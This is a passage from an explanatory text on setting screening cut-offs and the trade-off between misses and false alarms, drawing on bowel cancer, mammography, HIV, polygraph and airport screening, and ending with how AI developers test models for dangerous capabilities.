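If misses matter more, a programme can instead require a minimum sensitivity and accept the lowest false-positive rate that achieves it.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for any $\alpha$. For each test result, the clinic divides the probability of that result in a person with the condition by its probability in a person without it. It flags everyone for whom this ratio is at least some value $t$, and sets $t$ as low as the cap allows. The ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, so the cost-weighted method leads to a rule of the same form. The two methods differ only in whether they set $t$ from the prevalence and the costs or from the cap.

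With a single score, meeting the cap is easy. The clinic lowers the cut-off until a share $\alpha$ of healthy people would score above it. This requires no sick people, which suits anyone without labelled positives, but without them the clinic cannot measure its sensitivity. When a rule combines many measurements, the clinic needs known cases to learn which combinations point to disease. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that for such flexible rules, the sensitivity lost by learning from a limited number of cases shrinks, in the worst case, only as the inverse square root of that number, so halving the loss takes four times as many cases.

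A limit on workload is slightly different, because true positives take up follow-up appointments too. If hospitals can examine a share $w$ of everyone tested, and the prevalence is $\pi$, the limit is

$$\pi S + (1-\pi)F \le w$$

When a disease is rare, nearly everyone flagged is healthy, so a cap on false positives and a cap on workload give almost the same cut-off. The two cut-offs diverge when the prevalence changes. The next table uses the test from the earlier worked example, with scores that average 0 in healthy people and 2 in sick people.

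| Rule | Cut-off at 1% prevalence | Sensitivity | Cut-off at 5% prevalence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize expected cost, with $L$ = 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 0.17 | 97% |
| Flag at most 5% of healthy people | 1.64 | 64% | 1.64 | 64% |
| Flag at most 5% of everyone | 1.70 | 62% | 1.95 | 52% |

As the disease becomes more common, a clinic that minimizes expected loss loosens its cut-off. A clinic with a workload limit has to tighten its cut-off, because the additional sick people fill its appointments, and it ends up missing almost half of them. Tightening is a poor response to a more common disease, but a hospital with a fixed number of appointments may have no alternative.

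### Bowel cancer screening and the supply of colonoscopies

People collect a stool sample at home for the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces (µg/g). Programmes refer people for a colonoscopy if their reading is above the cut-off. During the colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and can remove polyps before they turn into cancer.

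England used a cut-off of 120 µg/g until 2026 and is now moving to 80. Scotland has always used 80, and the Netherlands uses 47. The results below come from Whyte and Sun's *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (2025), Public Health Scotland's *Scottish bowel screening programme statistics*, and the *Monitor Dutch colorectal cancer screening programme 2024* (2025) from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

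| Programme | Cut-off at the time | Period | Positive results | Cancers per 1,000 people tested | Cancers per 100 people examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 120 µg/g | 2023 | 1.8% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Scotland | 80 µg/g | May 2023 to April 2025 | 2.8% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Netherlands | 47 µg/g | 2024 | 4.5% | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Countries with lower cut-offs have more positive results and fewer cancers per examination, as expected. Yet Scotland, with a lower cut-off than England, finds no more cancers per 1,000 people. One likely reason is that Scotland invites people from age 50, while the English figures start at 54. Because of differences like this, comparisons between countries are a poor guide to what a new cut-off would do in any one of them.

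The Dutch programme began in 2014 with a cut-off of 15 µg/g, after several years of pilots. Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) report in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* that within months more people were taking part than in the pilots, a larger share of them were testing positive, and fewer of the positives had anything seriously wrong. Referrals exceeded the number of colonoscopies that hospitals could do, so the programme raised the cut-off to 47 µg/g halfway through the year. The share of positive results then fell to 6.7%, according to Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017) in *Real-Time Monitoring of Results During First Year of Dutch Colorectal Cancer Screening*. The positive predictive value for cancers and advanced adenomas, the polyps most likely to become cancerous, rose to 49.1%. The higher cut-off also missed more disease.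 *Incidence of interval colorectal cancer* mentions a working assumption that it would miss 12% of cancers.

The Dutch health ministry gave parliament a different reason for the higher cut-off. In its letter, Ministerie van VWS's *Preventief gezondheidsbeleid* (2019), it argued that the programme was exposing too many people without cancer or adenomas to the risks of colonoscopy, and that needless referrals could erode public support. It did not mention a shortage of colonoscopies. The new cut-off was meant to restore the balance of benefit and risk on which the Gezondheidsraad, the national health council, had based its advice in 2009. Gezondheidsraad's *Afkapwaarde in bevolkingsonderzoek darmkanker* (2019) gives much the same explanation. The shortage and the balance of benefit and risk may well both have influenced the decision, and a higher cut-off helped with both. The risks of colonoscopy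 are real but small. RIVM counts 194 complications in 59,576 colonoscopies in 2024, including two deaths.

In England the shortage has mattered even more. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, called for a more sensitive test in 2018. Whyte and Sun note that it recommended a cut-off of 20 µg/g and that ministers agreed. But Whyte and Sun estimate that this cut-off would raise positive results from about 103,000 to 394,000 a year, and England was still using 120 when they wrote. In January 2026 the health service settled on 80. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) predicts that about 3 in 100 participants will need further tests instead of 2, and that 35% more colonoscopies will find some 600 more cancers early each year. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026)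 places Lincolnshire in the first wave of the change, and the last areas should follow by March 2028. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) explains that screening centres need the time to recruit staff.

It will thus have taken ten years to reach a cut-off four times as high as the one recommended. A dispute about harms would not explain this well, since in Whyte and Sun's model a cut-off of 80 would eventually prevent 867 deaths a year. Screening also competes for colonoscopies with patients who have symptoms and patients whose earlier polyps need monitoring. English guidance is to refer people with symptoms at a reading of 10 µg/g. Someone with a reading of 50 is therefore referred urgently if they saw a doctor about bowel trouble, but gets no further tests if they took the screening test. The higher likelihood of cancer among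 people with symptoms justifies part of that difference.

A low cut-off increases demand for colonoscopies without adding appointments to meet it. In Scotland, a quarter of the people who tested positive never had a colonoscopy, mostly because they declined it or were medically unsuitable. Of those who did, only 41.5% had it within four weeks of referral, and 18.6% waited more than eight weeks.

A screening programme can also stay within a fixed number of colonoscopies by changing the ages it invites and the time between tests. *Optimalisatie van het Nederlandse Bevolkingsonderzoek naar Darmkanker* (Homan, van Wifferen and colleagues, February 2026) simulated 6,884 designs for the Dutch programme, varying both of these and the cut-off. Changing the cut-off alone achieved little. The most cost-effective design without separate schedules by age or sex kept the cut-off at 47 but tested people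 every year from age 50 to 75, which would require 57% more colonoscopies. If the number of colonoscopies could grow by no more than 5%, the best option was to raise the cut-off to 80 and test people every two years from age 50 to 80. That would gain 13 healthy life-years per 1,000 people and save €96,000, with slightly fewer colonoscopies than now. The higher cut-off would free appointments for people the programme does not currently test. In 2022, the health council had advised against changing the regular programme, according to RIVM's *Factsheet Bevolkingsonderzoek Darmkanker* (2025).

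### Working out the cost ratio behind a cut-off

A cap implies a cost ratio $L$, as the Youden index does. Calculating $L$ requires knowing how many more false alarms and detections each lower cut-off would bring. Whyte and Sun's estimates for England provide both.

| Cut-off (µg/g) | People examined per year | Cancers found | Extra people examined without cancer, per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
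| 120 | 78,522 | 6,292 | |
| 100 | 90,422 | 6,624 | 35 |
| 80 | 106,863 | 6,955 | 49 |
| 60 | 131,888 | 7,286 | 75 |
| 40 | 178,138 | 10,763 | 12 |
| 20 | 301,425 | 12,088 | 92 |

Lowering the cut-off from 100 to 80 means examining 49 more people without cancer for each additional cancer found. Lowering it further to 60 would mean examining 75 more for each. By stopping at 80, England is acting as if missing a cancer is between 49 and 75 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. On average, the programme examines only 14 people without cancer for each cancer it finds at a cut-off of 80, but most of those cancers would have been found at 120 anyway. Only the extra cancers and extra false alarms are relevant to the choice of cut-off.

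The result is rough, as the table's last column shows. The column should rise steadily as the cut-off falls, because lower readings are weaker evidence of cancer, but it drops from 75 to 12 and then jumps to 92. England does not examine people below its cut-off, so Whyte and Sun had to take the relative sensitivity of each cut-off from a 2014 pilot with only 73 cancers. The pilot found 44 of them at a cut-off of 60 and 65 at a cut-off of 40, and a few more or fewer cases would change the column considerably. The estimate that a cut-off of 80 will find 663 more cancers a year than 120 depends on a difference of four pilot cancers, which Whyte and Sun estimated by interpolating between other cut-offs. Early results also suggest that a lower cut-off finds more cancers. Eight services that tried it found more than 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps, according to NHS England.

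The implied cost ratio also depends on what counts as a case. If finding a high-risk polyp is as valuable as finding a cancer, England's choice implies a ratio between 8 and 13. Probably nobody values them equally, but removing polyps is half the purpose of the programme, so the right ratio for a cancer alone is lower than the one in the table.

The shortage of colonoscopies pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose an appointment would do an amount of good $v$ if another patient had it. A false alarm then costs $C_{FP}+v$, since it harms a healthy person and uses up the appointment. Missing a cancer costs $C_{FN}-v$, since it at least leaves the appointment free. A programme that weighs all this correctly will appear to have a cost ratio of

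$$\frac{C_{FN}-v}{C_{FP}+v}$$

If, for example, a missed cancer is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the benefit to the other patient would be twice the harm of a false alarm, the apparent ratio is 198/3, or 66, which is within the English range. A ratio of 66 could therefore mean that officials think a missed cancer is 66 times as bad as a false alarm, or that they think it is 200 times as bad but are short of colonoscopies. The shortage is the more plausible explanation because England originally planned a cut-off of 20.

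The Dutch change in 2014 allows a similar calculation from observed results. In the first round, the cut-off of 15 flagged 10.1% of participants and found 6.0 cancers per 1,000, while the cut-off of 47 flagged 6.3% and found 4.8. The lower cut-off caused about 31 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. But in a repeated programme, a later round often finds a cancer that an earlier one missed. When Kooyker and colleagues followed both groups into the next round two years later, the gap had narrowed from 1.2 cancers per 1,000 people to 0.6. Over both rounds, the lower cut-off caused about 44 more false alarms per additional cancer. The groups differed in age, and after adjustment the remaining difference in cancers was not statistically significant, so these ratios are approximate too. Still, England now seems to be accepting roughly the same number of false alarms per additional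 cancer that the Netherlands rejected in 2014.

### Recall rates in mammography

A radiologist reading a mammogram usually has no numerical cut-off to adjust. Breast screening programmes instead monitor the recall rate, the share of women they call back for further images. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (Park, Witowski and colleagues, 2025) gives 5% to 12% as the optimal range. The Dutch programme refers far fewer women. In 2019 it referred 5.9% of those attending for the first time and 1.9% of those who had attended before, whose earlier images help radiologists recognize what is normal for them.

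An older comparison suggests that the additional American recalls find little. Smith-Bindman and colleagues, in *Comparison of Screening Mammography in the United States and the United Kingdom* (2003), found that American programmes recalled about twice as many women as the British one but detected cancer at a similar rate. The detection rates aren't fully comparable, because Britain invites women only every three years, so cancers have longer to grow between screenings and there are more to find. In much of Europe two radiologists also read each mammogram, while American clinics usually rely on one. A second reader can improve accuracy as well as change the cut-off, so an American clinic that halved its recalls without adding one could expect to miss more cancers.

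Park and colleagues cite estimates that false-positive mammograms cost the United States $2.8 billion a year, while radiologists in community practice still miss one cancer in eight. They built an AI system that gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and asked how many examinations radiologists could safely skip. Using past examinations with known outcomes, they set the cut-off at the lowest score of any examination with cancer. 43.8% of all examinations scored below it. Skipping these would have avoided 31.7% of unnecessary recalls without missing any cancers in the data. This reverses the Neyman–Pearson criterion by fixing the sensitivity, here at 100%, and then minimising false alarms.

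This method works only with known cancers, which in this case pathologists had confirmed by biopsy, because the lowest-scoring one determines the cut-off. With only a few, the cut-off is unreliable. If researchers have $n$ known cancers and the next one comes from the same population, the chance that it scores below all of them is $1/(n+1)$, or 10% with nine known cancers and 1% with 99. The lowest score also tends to fall as researchers collect more cancers, so the estimated saving tends to be larger in a small study than in a large one. A single mislabelled examination can also move the cut-off.

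The 100% also covers only the cancers that someone found. Park and colleagues counted a breast as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days, so a breast with a tumour that nobody noticed in that time counted as healthy. Their analysis was retrospective. When they tried the system at 18 sites, radiologists still read the images themselves, with the system's assessment beside them.

### Screening donated blood for HIV

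Blood services can use a much lower cut-off than bowel screening programmes because they decide separately whether to use a donation and whether to tell the donor about an infection. A false alarm wastes only a pint of blood in the first decision but does serious harm in the second. Services therefore discard a donation after a positive result on a sensitive screening test, but run a confirmatory test before giving the donor a diagnosis.

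With the older tests that Swets and colleagues examined, a confirmatory test would prevent most false diagnoses. Among 100,000 low-risk donors, about 30 of them infected, the stricter of the two tests described earlier would flag 28 infected donors and about 5,000 healthy ones. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would have HIV. If a confirmatory test detected 99% of infections and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000, the service would tell about 27 infected donors and 5 healthy ones that they have HIV, and about 85% of the diagnoses would be correct. If the confirmatory test missed an infected donor, the blood would still not reach a patient, because the service would already have discarded it.

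This calculation assumes the two tests make errors independently. If a harmless substance in the blood causes false positives on both, the second test won't catch the first test's errors. Services do better with a confirmatory test that works on a different principle.

Used on the same donors, the more lenient screening test, which has a false-positive rate of 17%, would catch about one more infected donation and waste 12,000 more pints. A service that preferred it would be treating a missed infected donation as at least 13,000 times as bad as a wasted pint. That may be defensible when a patient's life is at stake, although a service short of blood would hesitate to throw away a sixth of its supply. Modern tests separate infected and healthy blood much better, so the choice is no longer so hard.

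Much of the contrast between HIV and bowel screening comes from their confirmatory tests. A laboratory can run a second HIV test without examining the donor. In bowel screening, the confirmatory test is a colonoscopy, which requires an appointment and unpleasant preparation and carries a small risk of injury, so each false alarm is far more burdensome.

### Agreeing on a cap and checking it

If every cap implies a cost ratio, a programme could instead state the ratio and calculate the cut-off from it. Defenders of caps can reply that a limit is much easier to agree on. In the Netherlands, people worried about hospital capacity, injuries or public trust could all support a cut-off of 47, but they would have had a harder time agreeing on how many colonoscopies are worth doing to find one cancer. People can also discuss a limit such as "three in 100 participants will need more tests" without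 any training in decision theory. Sumpter (2026), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, seeks a similar advantage with a rule for classification software, in which the user lowers the cut-off until a real case outscores a flagged one, for example, 60% of the time instead of half the time. That rule also implies a cost ratio, but the user never has to state it.

A cap is also easier to check. The Dutch programme could see within months that it was referring too many people, and it corrected the cut-off the same year. Missed cancers take much longer to count. RIVM estimates sensitivity from cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative test and before the next invitation, so it has to wait two years for those diagnoses and then for the cancer registry. Its December 2025 report gives the referral rate for 2024 but the sensitivity for 2021, when the test caught 73.1% of cancers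 by this measure. An auditor enforcing a minimum sensitivity would always have old figures, and a cancer that went undiagnosed for more than two years would never appear in them.

The drawback of this ease of checking is that a programme can keep within its referral limit every year while missing more cancers than anyone would accept, because the limit covers only the error that is quick to count. Capacity can also be expanded. England is hiring staff to make its new cut-off possible, and it could have started earlier or hired more. Officials who treat the present number of colonoscopies as fixed have already decided how much a missed cancer matters compared with the cost of training another endoscopist.

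To make that decision explicit, Whyte and Sun recommend comparing how often colonoscopies find cancer in people being screened, patients with symptoms and patients under monitoring, and calculating the net monetary benefit of each additional colonoscopy. A health service could then keep a simple limit for daily use and still see how much benefit it loses by having one. If an extra colonoscopy brought much more benefit than it cost, it would be sensible to pay for more and lower the cut-off.

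## Security screening when real threats are very rare

Bowel screening in England finds about one cancer per 1,000 people tested, and a colonoscopy then shows whether each positive result was right. Agencies that screen for spies or bombs are looking for something rarer, and their follow-up investigations are often less conclusive. Some experts conclude that no cut-off can make a weak test worth relying on when the target is so rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council report by a committee of US scientists, gives the fullest statement of this view. A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, blood flow and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which was legally required to test employees in sensitive jobs at its laboratories, asked the committee how well the polygraph identifies security risks. In the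 National Academies' press release *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the committee's chair, the statistician Stephen Fienberg, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument".

### The false positive index

The committee's main measure is the false positive index, the number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. With prevalence $\pi$ (the committee calls it the base rate), sensitivity $S$ and false-positive rate $F$, it is

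$$\text{index} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{F}{S}$$

The positive predictive value is one divided by one plus the index, so an index of 99 means that one in 100 flagged people is guilty.

The National Research Council assumed an equal-variance binormal model to work out how $F$ changes with $S$. This is the model from the earlier worked example, except that the average scores of innocent and guilty people can be any distance $d$ apart. The area under the ROC curve then equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an area of 0.90 means that $d$ is 1.81. A cut-off that catches 80% of the guilty is 0.84 below their average, which is 0.97 above the average of the innocent. Just under 17% of innocent people score above this cut-off. If one person in 1,000 is guilty, the test flags about 166 of the 999 innocent people for every 0.8 guilty ones, which gives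 an index of 208.

The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the report, lists the index for other cases. The values below are for an area of 0.90.

| Share of the guilty caught | 1 in 1,000 guilty | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 208 | 21 | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 70 | 7.0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 20 | 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

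Tightening the cut-off from the first row to the last divides the index by about ten, but the test then misses four guilty people in five. Moving from the right-hand column to the left multiplies the index by about 1,000. A police force that tests suspects, half of them guilty, and an agency that tests its whole staff can therefore get very different results from the same machine at the same cut-off.

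Under the same model, with one spy in 1,000 employees, an agency that tightened the cut-off further, until half of the employees it flagged were spies, would catch only about one spy in 250.

The committee warned against taking its numbers literally, since it chose the model for simplicity, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold for any realistic ROC curve. It also thought the polygraph's accuracy in real screening was very unlikely to be as high as an area of 0.90, partly because most studies tested people about a specific known event. With an area of 0.80, the three values in the first column become 452, 232 and 104.

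A test that is accurate enough can work even when its target is rare. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a test that caught 99% of the guilty and flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would have an index of 0.1, or about one false positive for every ten true positives. The committee's conclusion applies to tests with areas under the ROC curve from 0.60 to 0.90.

### "Suspicious" and "friendly" cut-offs

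The National Research Council calls a cut-off "suspicious" if it catches most of the guilty. In its main example, an agency gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, 20 of whom are serious security violators, and catches 16 of them. If the test's area under the ROC curve is 0.90, the agency also flags about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees. Only about 1% of the people flagged are violators, and their polygraph results don't distinguish them from the innocent people flagged. If the area were 0.80, the agency would flag about 3,600 innocent employees.

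The agency must then either investigate them all or damage the careers of hundreds of loyal people. The committee cites the Webster Commission, an official review of FBI security, which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly. False alarms can also harm security if an agency loses scarce experts or if capable people avoid applying.

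A "friendly" cut-off flags very few people, so most innocent people pass. The committee inferred that several agencies used one. In the Defense Department's programme, 290 of 8,784 examinations (3%) produced a significant response or substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow for years, the FBI tested about 700 people, and less than 1% had results that investigators could not resolve. When spies are rare, nearly all positives are false, so the share of positive results is close to the false-positive rate, and the corresponding sensitivity can be calculated from the model.

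| Area under the ROC curve | Spies caught if 3% test positive | Spies caught if 1% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 48% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 7% |

The inference is weaker for the FBI than for the Defense Department. The FBI's figure counts only cases that remained open after follow-up, so more people may have tested positive at first, and the initial cut-off may have been less friendly than assumed in the table.

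The committee thought Hanssen would probably have escaped detection if he had taken such a test three times in 15 years. If each test had a 13% chance of catching him and the results were independent, he would have had a 34% chance of testing positive at least once. That chance would have been 66% for a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, but the committee considered that accuracy too optimistic. Hanssen might also have learned to control his responses.

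The main argument for a friendly cut-off is deterrence. A person who expects to be caught may decide not to spy, or may confess during the examination, even if the machine would have detected nothing. The National Research Council accepted that this was likely, and added that deterrence works better when people are unsure where the cut-off lies and would weaken if everyone knew that nobody failed. But it found almost no research on how much the polygraph deters people, and no evidence that they confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe to be one. Deterrence may therefore be a reason to test people, but it is not evidence that those who pass are safe.

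The committee met officials at several agencies, including the FBI, and found that they nevertheless tended to treat a pass as clearance. Suppose again that there are 20 violators among 10,000 employees, and that a friendly cut-off flags 1% of the staff and catches 13% of the violators. A pass then lowers the chance that a given employee is a violator only from 0.20% to 0.18%. An agency that relaxed its other precautions because of that difference would be less secure than if it had never tested anyone. The committee's warning about false reassurance is perhaps its most useful one, because a programme with few positive results looks successful even when it is missing spies.

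### Who should make the trade-off

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph offered the energy laboratories "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It reached this conclusion without a formal cost-benefit analysis, which it advised against for polygraph policy because the evidence for many of the quantities was weak and no scientific scale could compare, say, morale at a laboratory with a slightly higher chance of catching a spy. It said scientists could estimate the likely consequences of each policy, but elected officials or their appointees should weigh them.

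Swets, who had long urged institutions to calculate their cut-offs from prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, was a member of the committee. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since a legislature can decide how much worse it is to miss a spy than to flag an innocent person, and statisticians can then calculate the cut-off. If that ratio isn't stated, though, officials may approve a cut-off that implies a ratio they would reject. Under the committee's model, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 and one spy in 1,000 employees, a cut-off that flags 1% of the staff is the best choice only if missing a spy is about 130 times as bad as flagging an innocent person. If a false alarm meant only a discreet check of someone's file, few politicians would publicly defend a ratio that low.

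When real threats are rare, officials may also overreact to the last mistake. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, suggests that well-publicized errors move the cut-offs of intelligence agencies and armed forces. In 1987 the crew of an American warship, the USS Stark, did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The next year another American warship, the USS Vincennes, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. American intelligence missed the attacks of September 2001 and then wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. These cases are only suggestive, since each event had many causes. But an institution that sees one real threat in a decade has little else to learn from, which is a reason to decide how to weigh missed threats against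 false alarms before the next error.

### How rarity affects human screeners

The false positive index holds sensitivity fixed as prevalence falls. That is reasonable for a machine, but people who search images by eye miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched displays somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

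Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food (*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*). Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | False-positive rate, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
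| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Without corrections, false alarms fell as misses rose, as they would if people had become stricter about reporting a tool. Under the equal-variance model, the distance $d$ between displays with and without tools is about 3.7 in all three rows, so the searchers seem to have moved along a single ROC curve. The close agreement is partly luck, because the last row rests on only about six false alarms. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found a similar pattern in a much larger body of evidence, 62 comparisons pooled from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that none was present, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell the two kinds of display apart did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts,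 so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The cost-weighted rule also sets a stricter cut-off when targets are rarer, so the searchers may have been acting rationally. This is still a problem for an airport, because its staff adjust the cut-off themselves and nobody has decided how much a missed bomb matters compared with a delayed passenger. A manager who tests screeners with frequent targets will overestimate their sensitivity when targets are rare.

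People who could reverse their answers missed only 10% of the rare tools, with no increase in false alarms, which complicates this explanation. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many misses were slips, in which a searcher saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. If so, letting screeners rewind the belt would be an easy fix. Other researchers have found the effect harder to remove, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Airports similarly insert artificial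 threats into X-ray images, which raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%, according to CASRA (2021), a Swiss research centre for aviation security.

Feedback may make laboratory results look worse than results in practice, where screeners seldom get it. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every display whether they had been right, presumably because they learned how rare targets were from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers.

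The rarity of each item matters too. Players of *Airport Scanner*, a phone game, looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in simulated bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players have less training than screeners and nothing at stake, so these percentages do not apply to airports. The pattern is still worrying, because a screener who often finds knives may have no practice at finding a rarer weapon that could bring down a plane.

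### Alarm rates at airports

Airports increasingly use software to help screeners. CASRA describes systems that mark areas of an X-ray image that might contain explosives, which even well-trained screeners can mistake for harmless organic material. A person then examines the marked area and can send the bag for a search. Regulators certify explosives detection machines against a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and keep the exact figures secret. This amounts to the Neyman–Pearson approach with a limit on each type of error, and a machine must meet both limits to pass.

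Staffing limits the alarm rate at a checkpoint, much as colonoscopy capacity limits bowel screening. Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour and has one officer to search bags by hand, at 20 an hour. The lane can then flag at most 10% of its bags. In 2018 American screeners found a gun in roughly one bag in 200,000. If they caught every gun, a 10% alarm rate would mean about 20,000 unnecessary searches per gun, taking an officer around 1,000 hours. The false positive index would be almost 100 times the polygraph's already high 208, and the index for bombs would be far higher still.

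Most people accept bag searches anyway, because a false alarm delays an innocent passenger by a few minutes and leaves no suspicion afterwards. The searches also deter some people from carrying weapons.

### When hundreds of false alarms are worthwhile

The airport example suggests a simple way to interpret the index. Compared with not testing, flagging people is worthwhile when the missed cases it prevents outweigh the false alarms it causes:

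$$\pi\,S\,C_{FN} > (1-\pi)\,F\,C_{FP}$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi S C_{FP}$ gives $L$ on the left and the false positive index on the right, so the index is the cost ratio at which testing breaks even. A test with an index of 208 is worse than no test if missing a spy is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but better than no test if missing a spy is 1,000 times as bad. For donated blood, the stricter of the older HIV tests had an index of almost 180, which was easily worthwhile because each false alarm meant discarding only a pint of blood.

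As in bowel screening, the best cut-off depends on the extra false alarms per extra catch, not the average. For the test in the first table, with one guilty person in 1,000, it is best to catch 80% if $L$ is about 890, 50% if it is about 190, and 20% if it is about 42. A spy who passes nuclear secrets to an enemy could easily do 890 times as much harm as an unnecessary background check, but perhaps not 890 times as much as ending an innocent physicist's career. Much of the dispute about a suspicious cut-off is therefore about what happens to the people it flags.

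A second test can clear most of the people wrongly flagged by the first, as it does in HIV screening. Suppose the agency that flagged 16 violators and 1,600 innocent employees had another test, independent of the polygraph, that caught 90% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent. Using it on everyone flagged would leave about 14 violators and 16 innocent people, so nearly half of the remaining suspects would be guilty. The National Research Council discussed this approach and advised agencies to use polygraph results only to prompt further testing and investigation. But the council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph to use as the second stage. Agencies could fully investigate everyone flagged instead, but that is expensive, which is why they were tempted to choose a friendly cut-off.

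A follow-up check helps only if it can recognize a real threat. The committee understood that the Energy Department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared the employee unless there had been a confession. This would happen if nearly everyone flagged was innocent, as was probably the case, but also if investigators could not recognize a careful spy. The committee noted that even if Hanssen had tested positive, he would not necessarily have been identified. Having a second screener check the same X-ray image has a similar weakness if both screeners expect to find nothing, because they are likely to miss the same items.

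An agency can also choose to test a group with a higher prevalence of real threats. The committee gives the example of detainees captured in Afghanistan in 2001, many of whom may have belonged to al-Qaeda. Interrogators could also ask them about details few outsiders would know, such as the layout of training camps. The Webster Commission proposed testing only the FBI staff who posed the greatest risk. This would reduce the total number of false alarms, but it would lower the index only if those employees were more likely to be spies, not just better placed to do damage.

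Low prevalence alone does not justify the pessimistic view of screening. That view is right about polygraph screening because the test is also weak, the follow-up is slow and unreliable, and a false alarm can ruin someone's career.

### Screening dozens of AI models

Screening frontier AI models involves far fewer tests than screening employees. Suppose developers together test 40 new models a year for one dangerous ability, with a false-positive rate of 17%. Even if no model had the ability, they would get about seven false alarms a year, compared with 1,600 in the polygraph example. Testing each model for four separate abilities would raise the number to about 27. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the ratio of false alarms to correct detections would be as bad as in screening for spies, but a few expert teams could still investigate every alarm.

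AI developers may also face fewer false alarms per catch than agencies screening for spies. An agency tests thousands of employees it has no particular reason to suspect, but a developer tests a model that is usually more capable than its predecessors, which may already have come close to the capability threshold. If the chance that such a model has crossed the threshold is 1 in 10, a test with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 that catches 80% of dangerous models raises only about two false alarms for each one it catches.

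Each false alarm could do much more harm, however. Unnecessary safeguards can obstruct legitimate users, and a delay of several months can cost a developer a great deal of revenue. A developer can limit this harm by responding to a positive result with further assessment first, as the committee advised for the polygraph, and reserving safeguards and delays for models that also fail the assessment. The assessors would then need a method of recognizing dangerous models that does not have the same blind spots as the first test. Otherwise they would clear nearly every model sent to them, and the developer could not tell whether the models were safe or the assessment was too weak.

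## How AI developers rule out danger with a margin

AI developers have almost no labelled positives, so they cannot choose a point on an ROC curve as a screening programme does. The leading developers instead set the cut-off well below the level of ability they fear, and add safeguards whenever they cannot rule that level out from the results.

This approach follows the rule-out test, which is so sensitive that a negative result is good evidence that the condition is absent, while a positive result calls only for more inquiry. In the earlier worked example, a cut-off of −0.15 caught 98.4% of positives and flagged 56% of negatives. If a test of AI models did as well, and a new model had a 10% chance of being dangerous, a score below the cut-off would reduce that chance to 0.4%, while a score above it would raise the chance only to 16%.

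A developer cannot measure the 98.4%, so it relies on an argument instead. If causing the harm requires a certain skill, every dangerous model must have that skill, and a good test of it will catch them all. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes multiple-choice biology questions as covering information that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

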